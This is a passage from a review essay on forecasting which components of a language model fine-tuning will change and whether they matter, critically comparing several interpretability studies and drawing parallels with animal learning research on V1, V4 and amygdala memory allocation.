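On biology, the chosen components beat the random ones by 2.0 points for forgetting and 1.6 for the science questions. On repeated patterns, the gaps were 0.3 and 0.8. The differences are in the direction the explanation predicts, but they are small, and there is only one task of each kind. Random components already made the model forget 95% of the patterns, which left little room for the chosen ones to do better.

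### Using the tuned model's circuit

If the problem is that the old circuit is out of date, the new one should work better. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic and then extracted its circuit. They went back to the starting model and trained only the components in that circuit. Accuracy improved on both arithmetic and the science questions.

This test requires a finished fine-tune, as does Mukherjee and colleagues' second run on the weights that had changed in the first, so it can't serve as a forecast, but it does suggest that a good enough forecast would be useful. It is also evidence against the idea that any fifth of the model would do equally well on arithmetic, although the researchers report the test for only one task.

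They also compared ways of finding the circuit in the starting model. On arithmetic, circuits found with gradients changed less during training than circuits found by learning which connections to remove (1.27 against 1.55). They suggest that gradients contain some information about how training will change the circuit, which fits the algebra of a single gradient step. But accuracy was nearly the same, at 73% and 74%.

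### Extrapolating from a trial run

Three of the same researchers developed this idea in August 2026. The method in *Beyond Static Interpretability* aims to predict which parts will matter in the tuned model, starting from a trial run on 1% of the training data:

1. Do the trial run and record the small change in the weights, Δθ.
2. Compute each part's importance in the starting model, E, by attribution patching.
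3. Compute S, the gradient of E with respect to the weights. This sensitivity term shows how quickly the part's importance changes as the weights move.
4. Assume that fine-tuning will continue in the direction of the trial run for K times the distance, and estimate the importance at the end.

The last step uses the formula

E(tuned) ≈ E(θ) + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where θ stands for the starting weights. The formula averages the rate of change at the start and at the end, then multiplies by the distance. The researchers repeat this for ten values of K, average the results and rank the parts.

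This can change the ranking. In an invented example, neuron A has an importance of 5, which falls by 0.1 with each step of size Δθ. Neuron B starts with an importance of 1, which rises by 0.2 per step at first and by 0.4 per step after 20 steps.

| | Starting model | After the trial run | Extrapolated, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 4.9 | 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 1.2 | 1 + ½ × (0.2 + 0.4) × 20 = 7 |

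A developer using static localisation would pick neuron A. One who measured importance straight after the trial run would also pick neuron A, because the weights have barely moved by then. Only a developer using the extrapolation would pick neuron B.

In the real rankings, even for the top components, the starting importance was at least ten times smaller than the extrapolated part. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of the trial run rather than on the old circuit.

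The method may be more complicated than it needs to be. Its formula already uses the weights θ + KΔθ, and adding K times the trial run's weight changes to the starting model produces a model with those weights. Attribution patching on that model would directly measure what the formula approximates. Chen and colleagues do not compare their method with this one, so it is unclear whether the sensitivity term helps or whether scaling up the trial run's changes is enough.

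The forecasts also require a choice of K. Values between 10 and 80 worked well for tasks on which the starting model scored near zero, and values below 10 worked best for tasks it could already do. The researchers found these ranges by checking the forecasts against fully tuned models, but a developer with a new task could still use them as a rule of thumb, since the starting model's accuracy is easy to measure before tuning.

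### Results on arithmetic

The researchers tested the forecasts by training only the 20% of Mistral-7B's weights that each method ranked highest. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic and on true-or-false logic problems.

| Weights trained | Arithmetic | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.7% | 69.3% |
| Random 20% | 43.8% | 88.3% |
| Most important in the starting model | 55.8% | 87.5% |
| Most important after the trial run | 87.2% | 92.8% |
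| Most important by extrapolation | 98.8% | 98.5% |

On arithmetic, measuring importance after the trial run instead of before it added 31 points, and extrapolating added another 12. On logic, static localisation did slightly worse than random choice. With longer numbers and more steps of calculation, accuracy fell sharply for static localisation and the trial run, but much less for extrapolation. This makes sense if harder tasks require larger changes to the model.

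These differences are large, but training all the weights scored only 15.7% on the arithmetic test, where guessing among the seven options would give 14.3%. Something evidently went wrong in full training, and a method that trains fewer weights could score well partly by avoiding that problem. This is less likely to explain the large gap between the random 20% and the trial run's choice, because both train the same number of weights.

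The answer options for 80 plus 29, for example, include "#####" and "dnfidlg" as well as numbers such as 4 and 54942, so a model can rule out several without doing the sum. The starting model scored near zero on both tasks, well below chance, which suggests that it was not answering in the required form. Part of what it learned from fine-tuning was probably just to reply with an option letter, or with "True" or "False".

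Chen and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers because these give cleaner circuits, but they acknowledge that most fine-tuning teaches models to write longer answers. Attribution patching needs a single number to represent the output. In an answer of several hundred tokens, different parts of the model may matter at different tokens, and it isn't obvious how to combine the results for each token into one ranking.

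Some of the published figures also need checking. In the comparison with other localisation methods, the extrapolation scores 86.31% on language understanding when it selects individual weights and 87.55% when it selects components. In the comparison with static localisation and the trial run, these scores are listed as 96.31% and 97.55%, exactly ten points higher. The method leads its competitors by one to three points if the lower scores are right, and by more than ten if the higher ones are. The trial run's arithmetic score, 87.16%, is also identical to that of an unrelated method called FLU, which may be a coincidence.

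### Overlap with the tuned model

Training results show which places are good to train. To test whether the forecast also identifies the parts that matter after unrestricted fine-tuning, the researchers compared each method's top 50 components with the fully tuned model's top 50. The methods score around 30. These scores must be percentages, because the tuned model scores 100 against itself, so 30 means about 15 shared components out of 50. The table gives the counts for whole components.

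| Task | Starting model | Trial run | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Naming who receives an object | 10 | 11 | 16 |
| Completing code documentation | 12 | 11 | 14 |

About one component would match by chance, so the starting model's circuit contains some information about the tuned model's circuit, even though it misses about four fifths of the top 50. The extrapolation finds a few more components on every task but still misses about two thirds. The researchers used this same overlap to find good values of K.

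The trial run has no advantage over the starting model here, although it was far more useful for choosing which weights to train for arithmetic. The tasks are different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that better training results don't prove a better forecast.

A top-50 overlap may not be the best measure either. In the extrapolated rankings, the top ten components account for nearly 90% of the total importance of the top 1,000. Missing one of these ten would matter much more than missing several of the other 40, but every miss lowers the overlap by the same amount.

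### Quiet neurons near their threshold

Short fine-tunes that teach a chat model a new behaviour concentrate their weight changes on a small pool of MLP neurons. In the working paper *Predicting Fine-Tuning Recruitment from Base-Model Gate Geometry*, Konrad (2026) tries to predict which individual neurons these will be without a trial run, using only the starting model and a small set of examples.

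The method depends on how neurons work in many recent models. Each neuron computes two numbers from its input, u and g. Its activation is

a = φ(g) · u

where φ is the gate. In Qwen models, φ(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)), which is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. A neuron with a large u can therefore still be silent because its gate is closed.

Fine-tuning can recruit neurons through two pathways, which Konrad calls redirect and latent. In the redirect pathway, the neuron is already active, and training redirects its output to a new use. In the latent pathway, the neuron is quiet because its gate is just short of opening, so a small change turns it on. The following example uses Qwen's gate with u fixed at 1 and assumes that fine-tuning raises g by 1 in each neuron.

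| Neuron | g | Activation before | Slope of the gate | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 3 | 2.86 | 1.09 | 3.93 |
| Quiet, near the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Quiet, gate firmly closed | −5 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

The second neuron goes from silent to clearly active, while the third barely reacts. But ranking the three by the size of their activation before training would put the second neuron last. Squaring the activations or taking their logarithm would not change this order, and neither would any other score that always rises with the size of the activation. No such score can therefore pick out the neurons that are about to switch on.

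Attribution patching similarly assigns zero importance to a neuron that is inactive on both the clean and the corrupted input, because it multiplies the gradient by the activation difference, which is zero. This may be one reason static localisation misses parts that the tuned model needs. The sensitivity term in *Beyond Static Interpretability* could in principle detect such a neuron, because it includes how quickly the activation difference grows as the weights change.

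Konrad's Input Sensitivity Score combines the gate's output with its slope, so a neuron at the threshold can score highly even while it is silent. The forecast multiplies this score by the size of the gradient. If this gradient is that of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation, the product approximates how much the first step of gradient descent would change the neuron's incoming weights.

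Konrad scored every neuron in one layer of each of two models before fine-tuning, then counted how many of the top 50 were among the neurons that fine-tuning recruited.

| Score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Input Sensitivity Score × gradient | 41 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Best score that rises with activation | 36 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Size of activation alone | 28 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

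In Gemma, the layer has 9,216 neurons and the recruited pool has 398, so 50 random neurons would include 50 × 398 / 9,216, or about 2, from the pool. All three scores do far better than that. The score in the middle row must use something besides activation, presumably the gradient, because otherwise it would produce the same ranking as the bottom row. The fairest test of the new score is therefore to compare 41 with 36, and 25 with 18. The new score did better in both models, but each list had only 50 neurons from one layer, so the gaps of five and seven could be partly luck.

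The pool of 398 combines the neurons recruited by all the fine-tuning tasks. A forecast neuron counts as a hit if any task recruited it, even if the task being forecast did not. A list of neurons that almost any fine-tune would recruit could therefore score well while containing little information specific to a dataset. Comparing each forecast's score on its own task's neurons with its score on the other tasks' neurons would show how much the training examples contribute.

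An auditor may care more about how many recruits a list misses than about how many of its entries are correct. A list of 50 neurons can include at most 13% of a pool of 398 recruits. Konrad's list included 41, or 10%, so an auditor who checked only those 50 neurons would overlook the other 357 recruits in that layer.

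## Whether the places that change most are the ones the task depends on

An auditor who knows where a model will change still has to find out whether its behaviour depends on those places. In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared how much each layer changed with that layer's causal importance in the same fine-tuned models.

### Change and importance in four models

They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, which have 124 million to 7 billion weights. The three tasks were classifying the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French, with two datasets for each.

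The answers read from each layer's activations changed mostly in the late layers, as CKA did. Changes in attention followed no common pattern across models and tasks. They were much larger in Llama-3.2-1B (a divergence of about 7 to 10) than in Llama-2-7B (0 to 1).

Li and colleagues measured importance in the tuned models with edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components. They selected the 400 highest-scoring connections and added up the scores in each layer. A model that used only these connections kept at least 90% of its performance. Corrupting them lowered performance by 13 to 38 percentage points more than corrupting 400 random connections did.

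The importance was concentrated in certain layers. On a scale where 0 means that one layer has all of it and 1 means that every layer has an equal share, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, consistently lower than the scores for attention change. In a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B, a score of 0.40 corresponds to three layers sharing all the importance equally, and 0.74 to about eight.

The most important layers were often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues call the correlation between change and importance weak but give no coefficient, so its strength is hard to judge. Their method also exaggerates how much more concentrated importance is than change, because it counts attention change in every head but keeps only 400 connections when measuring importance, so some layers get an importance of zero.

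A more basic problem with the comparison is that a layer can be important to the task without having changed. Suppose layer 3 detects the word "tedious", layer 11 turns it into the label "negative", and fine-tuning alters only layer 11. Corrupting either layer ruins the answer, so both are important. Importance and change would then correlate weakly, even though the change to layer 11 produced the whole improvement. To find out whether a change matters, a researcher has to undo it, as Liu and colleagues did by restoring the starting weights.

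Zhao and colleagues also swapped layers between the starting and fine-tuned models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered the score on a broad multiple-choice exam by 0.1 percentage points, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are too small to show which changes matter.

Li and colleagues also ignore the sign of each connection's score, so a component with high importance does not necessarily help. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads that reduce accuracy. They used one set of examples to choose up to three heads, set those heads' outputs to zero, and tested the model on other examples. SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. In the other 11 combinations of model and task, accuracy rose by 1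 to 6 points.

### When two tasks share components

Li and colleagues also asked whether importance could predict side effects. They fine-tuned each model on one task, tested it on a very different one, and counted how many of the top 400 components the two tasks shared. They report that more overlap was associated with a larger loss on the second task in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small.

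Their published figures support this for only two of the models. If every listed change is a loss, the rank correlation across the 24 pairs of tasks is about 0.6 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B, but about 0 for GPT-2 Small and −0.2 for Llama-2-7B.

In the two models where the correlation holds, Li and colleagues then froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest on the first task. In all nine runs, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%. This suggests that changing the shared components causes some of the damage. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can forget, and they don't report a run with the same number of unrelated components frozen. They also don't report how well these models learned the first task.

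### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Research on editing facts had already raised doubts about using importance to choose where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested causal tracing, a method for locating a fact in a model. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
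2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability drops to 0.1%.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion weights. They then used ROME, a method that edits one MLP weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one at each of nine layers.

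Edits were not reliably more successful at layers where restoring activations helped more. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, editing success should rise with the effect of restoring activations, but the correlation between them was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the effect of restoring activations raised this only to 94.8%.

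Layer number probably explains so much of the variation because the last layer is a bad choice. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Such high scores also leave little for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation even with three other editing methods and four altered versions of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. It did best when the researchers edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which closely matches what tracing measures.

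Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) supports the first suggestion. It describes training LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 facts, one module in one layer at a time. Nearly all of the 160 possible places worked almost perfectly.

### Later attempts to find the best layer

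Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, argue that there is a good layer to edit, but that causal tracing is the wrong way to find it. Using three models and five datasets, they compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact. The difference in scores was not statistically significant in 5 of the 15 cases, and it was small in most of the others. One of the largest gaps was for GPT-2 XL on a set of biographies, where the single layer scored 82.6% and the best layer for each fact scored 89.0%. The layer chosen using causal tracing scored 68.9%.

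Their own method takes a sample of proposed edits and, without making them, computes gradients for both the old answer and the desired new one. They report that it chose better layers than causal tracing did. This makes sense because the error signal in a gradient step depends on the new answer, which tracing never uses.

There may be no single layer that is best for every purpose. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines how well an edit made in English carries over to the model's representations in other languages. For Hindi, the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 4 to 24 depending on the fact, and no layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts.

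Tracing has done better in some other kinds of model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits worked better at the layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in several passes instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so the researchers chose the layers by trying them. Tracing can therefore suggest a rough region, but a developer should still test the layers in it.

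### The best layers to train depend on what is new

Most fine-tuning adapts a model to new kinds of input or output, rather than changing one fact at a time as editing does. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that the best layers to train depend on how the new data differs from the old. Training only the first few layers worked best when the new images were corrupted versions of familiar ones, but other layers worked best for other kinds of difference. Across seven tasks, training a suitable subset of layers matched or beat common fine-tuning methods.

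Language models show a similar dependence on the task. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that, for teaching models to answer in the intended language, training only the last layer worked best for Bloom-7.1B and training only the last two worked best for Qwen-3-32B. For translation, *LLaMAX2* (2025) reports the best results from training the bottom four layers together with the top fifteen. On grade-school arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest OLMo2 model scored 13.5% when they trained only its last fifth and 19% when they trained every layer. The late layers usually change most in all of these settings, but they are a good place to train in only some of them.

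In the most detailed recent test, *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) divided five vision-language-action models, which control robots, into three to six regions each, such as the vision encoder, the language model and the part that outputs movements. They trained one region at a time and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. In all five models, changes in lighting and colour moved the vision encoder's weights most, reworded instructions moved the language model's weights most, and new objects mainly affected the vision encoder and the movement part.

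Here, the regions whose weights changed most when trained alone also restored the most performance, with a median correlation of 0.87. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because training each region alone tests what its own change can achieve. In ordinary fine-tuning, all the regions change together and may compensate for one another.

Syed and colleagues also forecast the ranking without fine-tuning. They used ten unlabelled observations to estimate, for each region, how unfamiliar the new inputs were and how sensitive the model's output was to that region's weights. The forecast had a median rank correlation of 0.91 with the measured weight changes. With only three regions, though, the correlation for a ranking without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Vision encoders also tended to rank high whatever the change, but the researchers did not test a fixed ranking of regions as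 a baseline.

They then used the forecast to decide how much LoRA capacity to give each region. The table shows how often OpenVLA-OFT completed simulated tasks after lighting, layout, objects and instructions had all changed. The model in each row has about the same number of trainable weights.

| Where the capacity went | Success |
|---|---|
| Random regions | 42.8% |
| Only the region that changes most | 56.1% |
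| Evenly across the model | 62.4% |
| In proportion to the forecast | 73.4% |
| In proportion to the measured change | 73.8% |

The forecast worked almost as well as the real measurements, but training only the top region was worse than spreading the capacity evenly. That is understandable when everything about the task has changed at once. A developer who trains only the region forecast to change most, and ignores the others, can get worse results even if the forecast is right.

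In one language-model experiment, the improvement depended on the layers that changed. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) took an encoder that normally learns to fill in hidden words, trained it for a while to predict the next word, then returned to the usual objective. This detour changed the low layers and raised the average score on eight tasks to 61.6%. Freezing the low layers during the detour reduced the score to 59.3%, which was not reliably different from the score with no detour. Freezing the middle layers instead gave a score of 61.2%.

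But copying the changed low layers into a model that had skipped the detour made its representations worse than those of either original model. In the model that took the detour, the other layers had adapted to the changed ones. Any swapping test can therefore make a useful change look harmful.

### Large internal changes and small changes in the answers

The size of the total change inside a model could still predict how much its answers will change. One way to measure it is the Tuning Contribution, which Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, calculate separately for each prompt. They run the tuned model and, at every layer, also pass the current activations through the starting model's version of that layer. The difference between the two outputs is the layer's fine-tuning component. If F is the sum of these components over all layers, and P is the sum of the starting layers'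 outputs, then for the last token of the prompt

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A value of 0.2 means that fine-tuning accounts for a fifth of the total.

The separate components would be useful for scoring forecasts because both versions of a layer receive the same input. If a layer's output changes only because earlier layers changed, its component is zero, whereas CKA and Procrustes distance would count the inherited change.

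Nuti and colleagues prove that if the fine-tuning components stay small at every depth, the final activations can't move far from the starting model's. Their bound on this distance grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it may be too loose to be useful in a deep model. The final activations can also stay close to the starting model's when the components are large, because one layer may cancel another's change. TuCo can be low in that case too, because it adds up the components before measuring their size.

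The components affect behaviour. Making them all 25% larger in Llama 2 13B increased its agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. TuCo was also lower on prompts that got a harmful answer than on prompts that did not, fairly reliably in four of six models. But internal change can increase while output change decreases. When Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question, TuCo rose while the difference between the two models' final activations at first fell.

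A blog post makes a stronger claim. Blackwell, in *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, reports 12 LoRA runs, with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion weights each trained on four kinds of text. Blackwell used crosscoder features to measure internal change and the divergence between next-token predictions to measure output change. These are the results for the largest model:

| Training text | Internal change | Output change |
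|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 340.2 | 0.48 |
| Seneca's letters | 99.5 | 1.24 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 77.1 | 0.72 |
| Instructions and answers (Alpaca) | 39.8 | 1.41 |

The rank correlation is −0.80, which Blackwell interprets as evidence that internal and output change work against each other at this scale. But it comes from only four runs, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Four of those orders give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. Across all 12 runs, the correlation is +0.71. Blackwell attributes this to larger models having larger values on both measures. That is plausible, but only the four runs then support the negative relationship.

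The result also depends on the measure of internal change. By CKA in the late layers, the Alpaca model changed the most, not the least, and it also had the largest output change. The runs show that a large crosscoder score need not mean a large change in the answers, but they don't establish that the two generally move in opposite directions.

### What a correct forecast would reveal about behaviour

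If a forecast correctly shows that fine-tuning will change no weights before layer 20, an auditor who uses a probe on layer 15 to detect harmful requests could keep using it afterward without retraining. The auditor should test the probe again if the forecast shows large changes at layer 15.

The forecast would not show whether the model will become more helpful or more dangerous. Two datasets could change layer 20 by the same amount in opposite directions, one strengthening refusals and the other weakening them. A component that is predicted not to change isn't necessarily safe to ignore, since its causal importance could still rise. The places with the largest expected change also may not be the best ones to train, because the best places depend on the task.

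For behaviour, it would be more useful to forecast the effect of restoring each layer's starting weights after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues made this kind of forecast, but only for test loss. Measuring refusals or harmful answers instead would show whether a forecast can find the layers responsible for a particular side effect.

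## Which neurons change when animals are trained

Some experiments on animal learning provide evidence that research on fine-tuning mostly lacks. Researchers have altered a group of neurons before learning to see whether the memory would form in those neurons, and have used recordings from before learning to predict what an animal could learn that day. Brains and artificial networks learn in different ways, so these results can't show where fine-tuning will change a language model.

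### Neurons that can already tell the difference

Perceptual learning is getting better, through practice, at telling similar sights or sounds apart. In many experiments, researchers train monkeys to distinguish lines that differ slightly in orientation. Each neuron in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, responds most to one orientation. Many neurons in V4, a later visual area, do too. A neuron's tuning curve is a graph of its response against orientation.

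Neurons that prefer the trained orientation are not the most useful for this task, because a tuning curve is nearly flat at its peak. Suppose a monkey has to tell 135° from 145°, and every neuron has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a maximum of 10 and a standard deviation of 30°.

| Preferred orientation | Response to 135° | Response to 145° | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135° | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
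| 105° | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 45° | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The neuron that prefers 105° separates the two lines nearly four times as well as the one that prefers 135°. A researcher can calculate this before training, and could use it to predict that the neurons with the steepest tuning curves at the trained orientation will change most.

Recordings from monkeys give this forecast some support. *Top-Down Inputs Enhance Orientation Selectivity in Neurons of the Primary Visual Cortex* describes an experiment in which training sharpened the tuning curves of only the V1 neurons most likely to encode the trained orientation. Their curves became steeper at that orientation.

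Raiguel, Vogels and colleagues (2006), in *Learning to See the Difference Specifically Alters the Most Informative V4 Neurons*, found larger changes in V4 than others had found in V1. Tuning curves became steeper around the trained orientation, mostly in the neurons most informative about small differences there. V4 responses also became less variable and more selective for orientation overall, so the forecast fits only the changes specific to the trained orientation.

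A simpler rule predicts that neurons preferring orientations near the trained one change most. These are different neurons, and in the table the 135° neuron would rank first. Another group's recordings in V4 fit this rule better, because responses strengthened and tuning curves narrowed most in neurons that preferred orientations close to the trained range.

Training can also move the steepest part of a neuron's response curve. In *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding*, Sanayei, Chen and colleagues (2018) recorded from V4 while monkeys learned to sort images by contrast, and found that the steepest part shifted towards the boundary between the two categories. A forecast based on how steep the curves are at the boundary before training could therefore give a low rank to neurons that later become useful.

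The V1 experiment compared trained neurons with untrained ones, so it does not show the trained neurons' curves before training. An experiment on tree shrews, small mammals related to primates, avoided this problem by imaging V1 neurons over many days. According to Neuroscience News' *Spot the Difference*, Schumacher and colleagues trained the animals to distinguish between similar orientations. The changes occurred only in neurons whose tuning before training suited them to recognising the rewarded stimulus.

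This comes close to testing the forecast, because tuning was measured before the neurons changed. But even if only well-suited neurons change, many well-suited neurons may stay the same. Predicting that all of them will change would then miss few changes but produce many false alarms.

### When only the read-out changes

*Physiological correlates of perceptual learning in monkey V1 and V2* (Ghose, Yang and Maunsell, 2002) reports very little change in V1 or in V2, the next visual area, after monkeys trained for more than six months on orientations around one value in one part of the visual field. The monkeys became much better at the task than untrained monkeys or people.

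Yet the neurons covering the trained part of the visual field were in most respects indistinguishable from those covering a part on the opposite side. Slightly fewer of them preferred orientations near the trained one, but this slightly weakened V1's response to that orientation, so it could not explain the improvement. Models suggested that the monkeys had instead learned to combine the same V1 and V2 signals better. The improvement also depended little on where in the visual field the lines appeared. Each V1 neuron covers only a small part of the field, so this fits a change at a later stage.

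Law and Gold (2009), in *Reinforcement learning can account for associative and perceptual learning*, describe a similar result from their earlier experiment, in which monkeys learned to judge the direction of motion. The monkeys got better at the task without any improvement in the signals in MT, an area that represents motion. Activity changed instead in LIP, an area involved in turning those signals into a decision.

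They then built a model in which the difference between expected and actual reward adjusts the connections from simulated MT neurons to the decision. Learning strengthened the connections from the most sensitive neurons, while the neurons' own responses stayed the same.

A neuron identified by the same measurement before training may therefore change its own activity, or the rest of the brain may use that activity differently. Suppose neuron A's responses to two stimuli differ by 2 and neuron B's by 0.5. The decision depends on the sum of these differences, each multiplied by a connection strength of 0.5, so the total evidence is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Doubling the strength of A's connection raises the total to 2.25. Doubling A's difference to 4 instead has the same effect. The animal improves equally in both cases, and a recording before training picks out A in both, but A's activity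 changes only in the second.

Informative neurons are good candidates for a change in read-out because of how a gradient step updates their outgoing connections. If the errors on the two stimuli are equal in size and opposite in sign, the total update to each connection is proportional to the difference between its neuron's responses to those stimuli. A's outgoing connection would therefore change four times as much as B's. How much A's own responses change depends on different quantities, including the error signal that reaches A and the activity of the neurons that feed it.

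Yoshida and colleagues proposed much the same explanation for their vision-language model, whose answers improved while probes of its representations hardly changed.

Even a change in a sensory neuron's responses may originate in another brain area. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* (2026), two monkeys learned to find a contour of aligned bars hidden among random ones. The early part of the response in visual area V4 stayed the same throughout training. The later part improved, then declined when the researchers rotated the contour by 90°. Signals from other areas had time to return to V4 before the later part of the response, so the connections that changed may be in those areas.

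### Calculating the responses after training

Failor, Carandini and Harris (2021), in *Learning orthogonalizes visual cortical population codes*, asked whether a simple rule could transform neurons' responses before training into their responses afterwards. Five mice learned to turn a wheel to move striped patterns on a screen, bringing a 45° pattern to the centre and moving a 90° pattern away from it. A 68° pattern did not indicate which way to turn. The researchers recorded about 4,000 V1 neurons at a time before and after training, while the mice watched the patterns without doing the task.

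After training, fewer neurons responded most strongly to 45° or 90°. This loss was limited to weakly tuned neurons, those whose responses differed little between orientations. To explain the changes, Failor and colleagues used the model

response after training = g(response before training)

where the function g depends on the stimulus but is the same for every neuron. For 45° and 90°, g was more convex than for 68°. This means its curve bent upwards more, so it reduced weak and moderate responses but largely preserved strong ones.

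A simple function with this property is g(r) = r²/10. The table applies it to three invented neurons.

| Neuron | Response to 45° and 90° before | Response to 45° and 90° after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 2 | 10 and 0.4 |
| B | 5 and 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| C | 2 and 10 | 0.4 and 10 |

B, which responds moderately to both patterns, changes most. The cosine similarity between the population's responses to the two patterns falls from 0.50 to 0.13, so the patterns become easier to treat differently. Failor and colleagues also found in the mice that the broadly tuned neurons changed most and that the responses to 45° and 90° became less alike. Applying the fitted functions to the tuning curves from before training closely reproduced those from after training.

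The match shows that one rule can describe many apparently unrelated changes. But the researchers needed the responses from after training to fit the functions, so they have not yet forecast any changes. To do that, one would have to fit the functions in some mice and apply them to others. The researchers also fitted averages over groups of similarly tuned neurons, and individual neurons could depart considerably from the rule.

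The rule also conflicts with the idea that the most informative neurons change most. The two patterns here are 45° apart, so the neurons that best distinguish them are strongly tuned and prefer one of the two. Those neurons largely kept their responses. This result may differ from Raiguel and colleagues' because the species was different or because the discrimination was much easier.

V1 already contained the information the mice needed. A classifier using the recorded activity identified the orientation in 799 of 800 trials before training and in all 808 afterwards. Failor and colleagues suggest that the connections carrying visual input to V1 need not have changed. Instead, after learning, the important patterns might trigger a feedback signal that changes how readily V1 neurons respond to their usual input. The suppression of weak responses varied from trial to trial across the whole population,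 which fits a fast signal better than a lasting change in each neuron's connections.

### Steering a memory into chosen neurons

All of these experiments measured neurons without controlling which ones would learn. Research on fear memories in mice tried to choose the neurons in advance. A mouse that hears a tone just before a mild foot shock later fears the tone alone. This memory depends on the lateral amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, but only some of the neurons there take part. The process that determines which ones do is called memory allocation.

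In 2007, Han and colleagues tested whether CREB, a protein that controls the activity of many genes, influences which neurons store a memory. As *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* explains, CREB was already known to matter for memory, and in the developing brain it affects how inputs from the two eyes compete for neurons, so it might also affect how neurons compete to store a memory. Fear conditioning was a convenient test because a single pairing of tone and shock can create a lasting memory.

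*Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* describes the experiment:

1. Use a virus to raise CREB levels in some neurons of the lateral amygdala and mark them with a fluorescent protein.
2. Teach the mouse to fear a tone.
3. Play the tone again 24 hours later, and five minutes after that examine the neurons for Arc, a gene that neurons switch on when they have recently been active.

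According to the same review, neurons with extra CREB were three times as likely as their neighbours to have switched on Arc.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. If the researchers had only measured CREB and found that neurons with more of it usually joined the memory, the real reason could have been that those neurons also received stronger input from the tone. The virus should reach neurons regardless of how strongly the tone drives them, so the two groups should be similar on average except for the treatment. The treatment also came before learning, so the memory can't have caused the difference in CREB.

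A known cause can still give an inaccurate forecast. If 10% of ordinary neurons joined the memory, tripling that probability would mean that about 30% of treated neurons joined (25% if the odds tripled instead). A prediction that every treated neuron would join would therefore be wrong for most of them. Natural differences in CREB between neurons may also be smaller than those a virus creates, in which case measuring CREB in an untreated mouse would predict even less.

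CREB probably works at least partly by making neurons more excitable, so they need less input to fire. *Writing the Engram*, a review, reports that more excitable neurons developed stronger connections than their neighbours and were more likely to become part of the memory. Rogerson, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2016) used light to control genetically altered neurons, a method called optogenetics, and concluded that both CREB and excitability affect which neurons store the memory (*Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories*).

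There may be other ways that CREB affects which neurons store a memory. Sargin, Mercaldo and colleagues (2013), in *CREB regulates spine density of lateral amygdala neurons*, found that CREB also affects the number of dendritic spines, the small bumps where a neuron receives most of its excitatory input. They also note that neurons with reduced CREB function seem to be left out of the memory, so the effect works in both directions.

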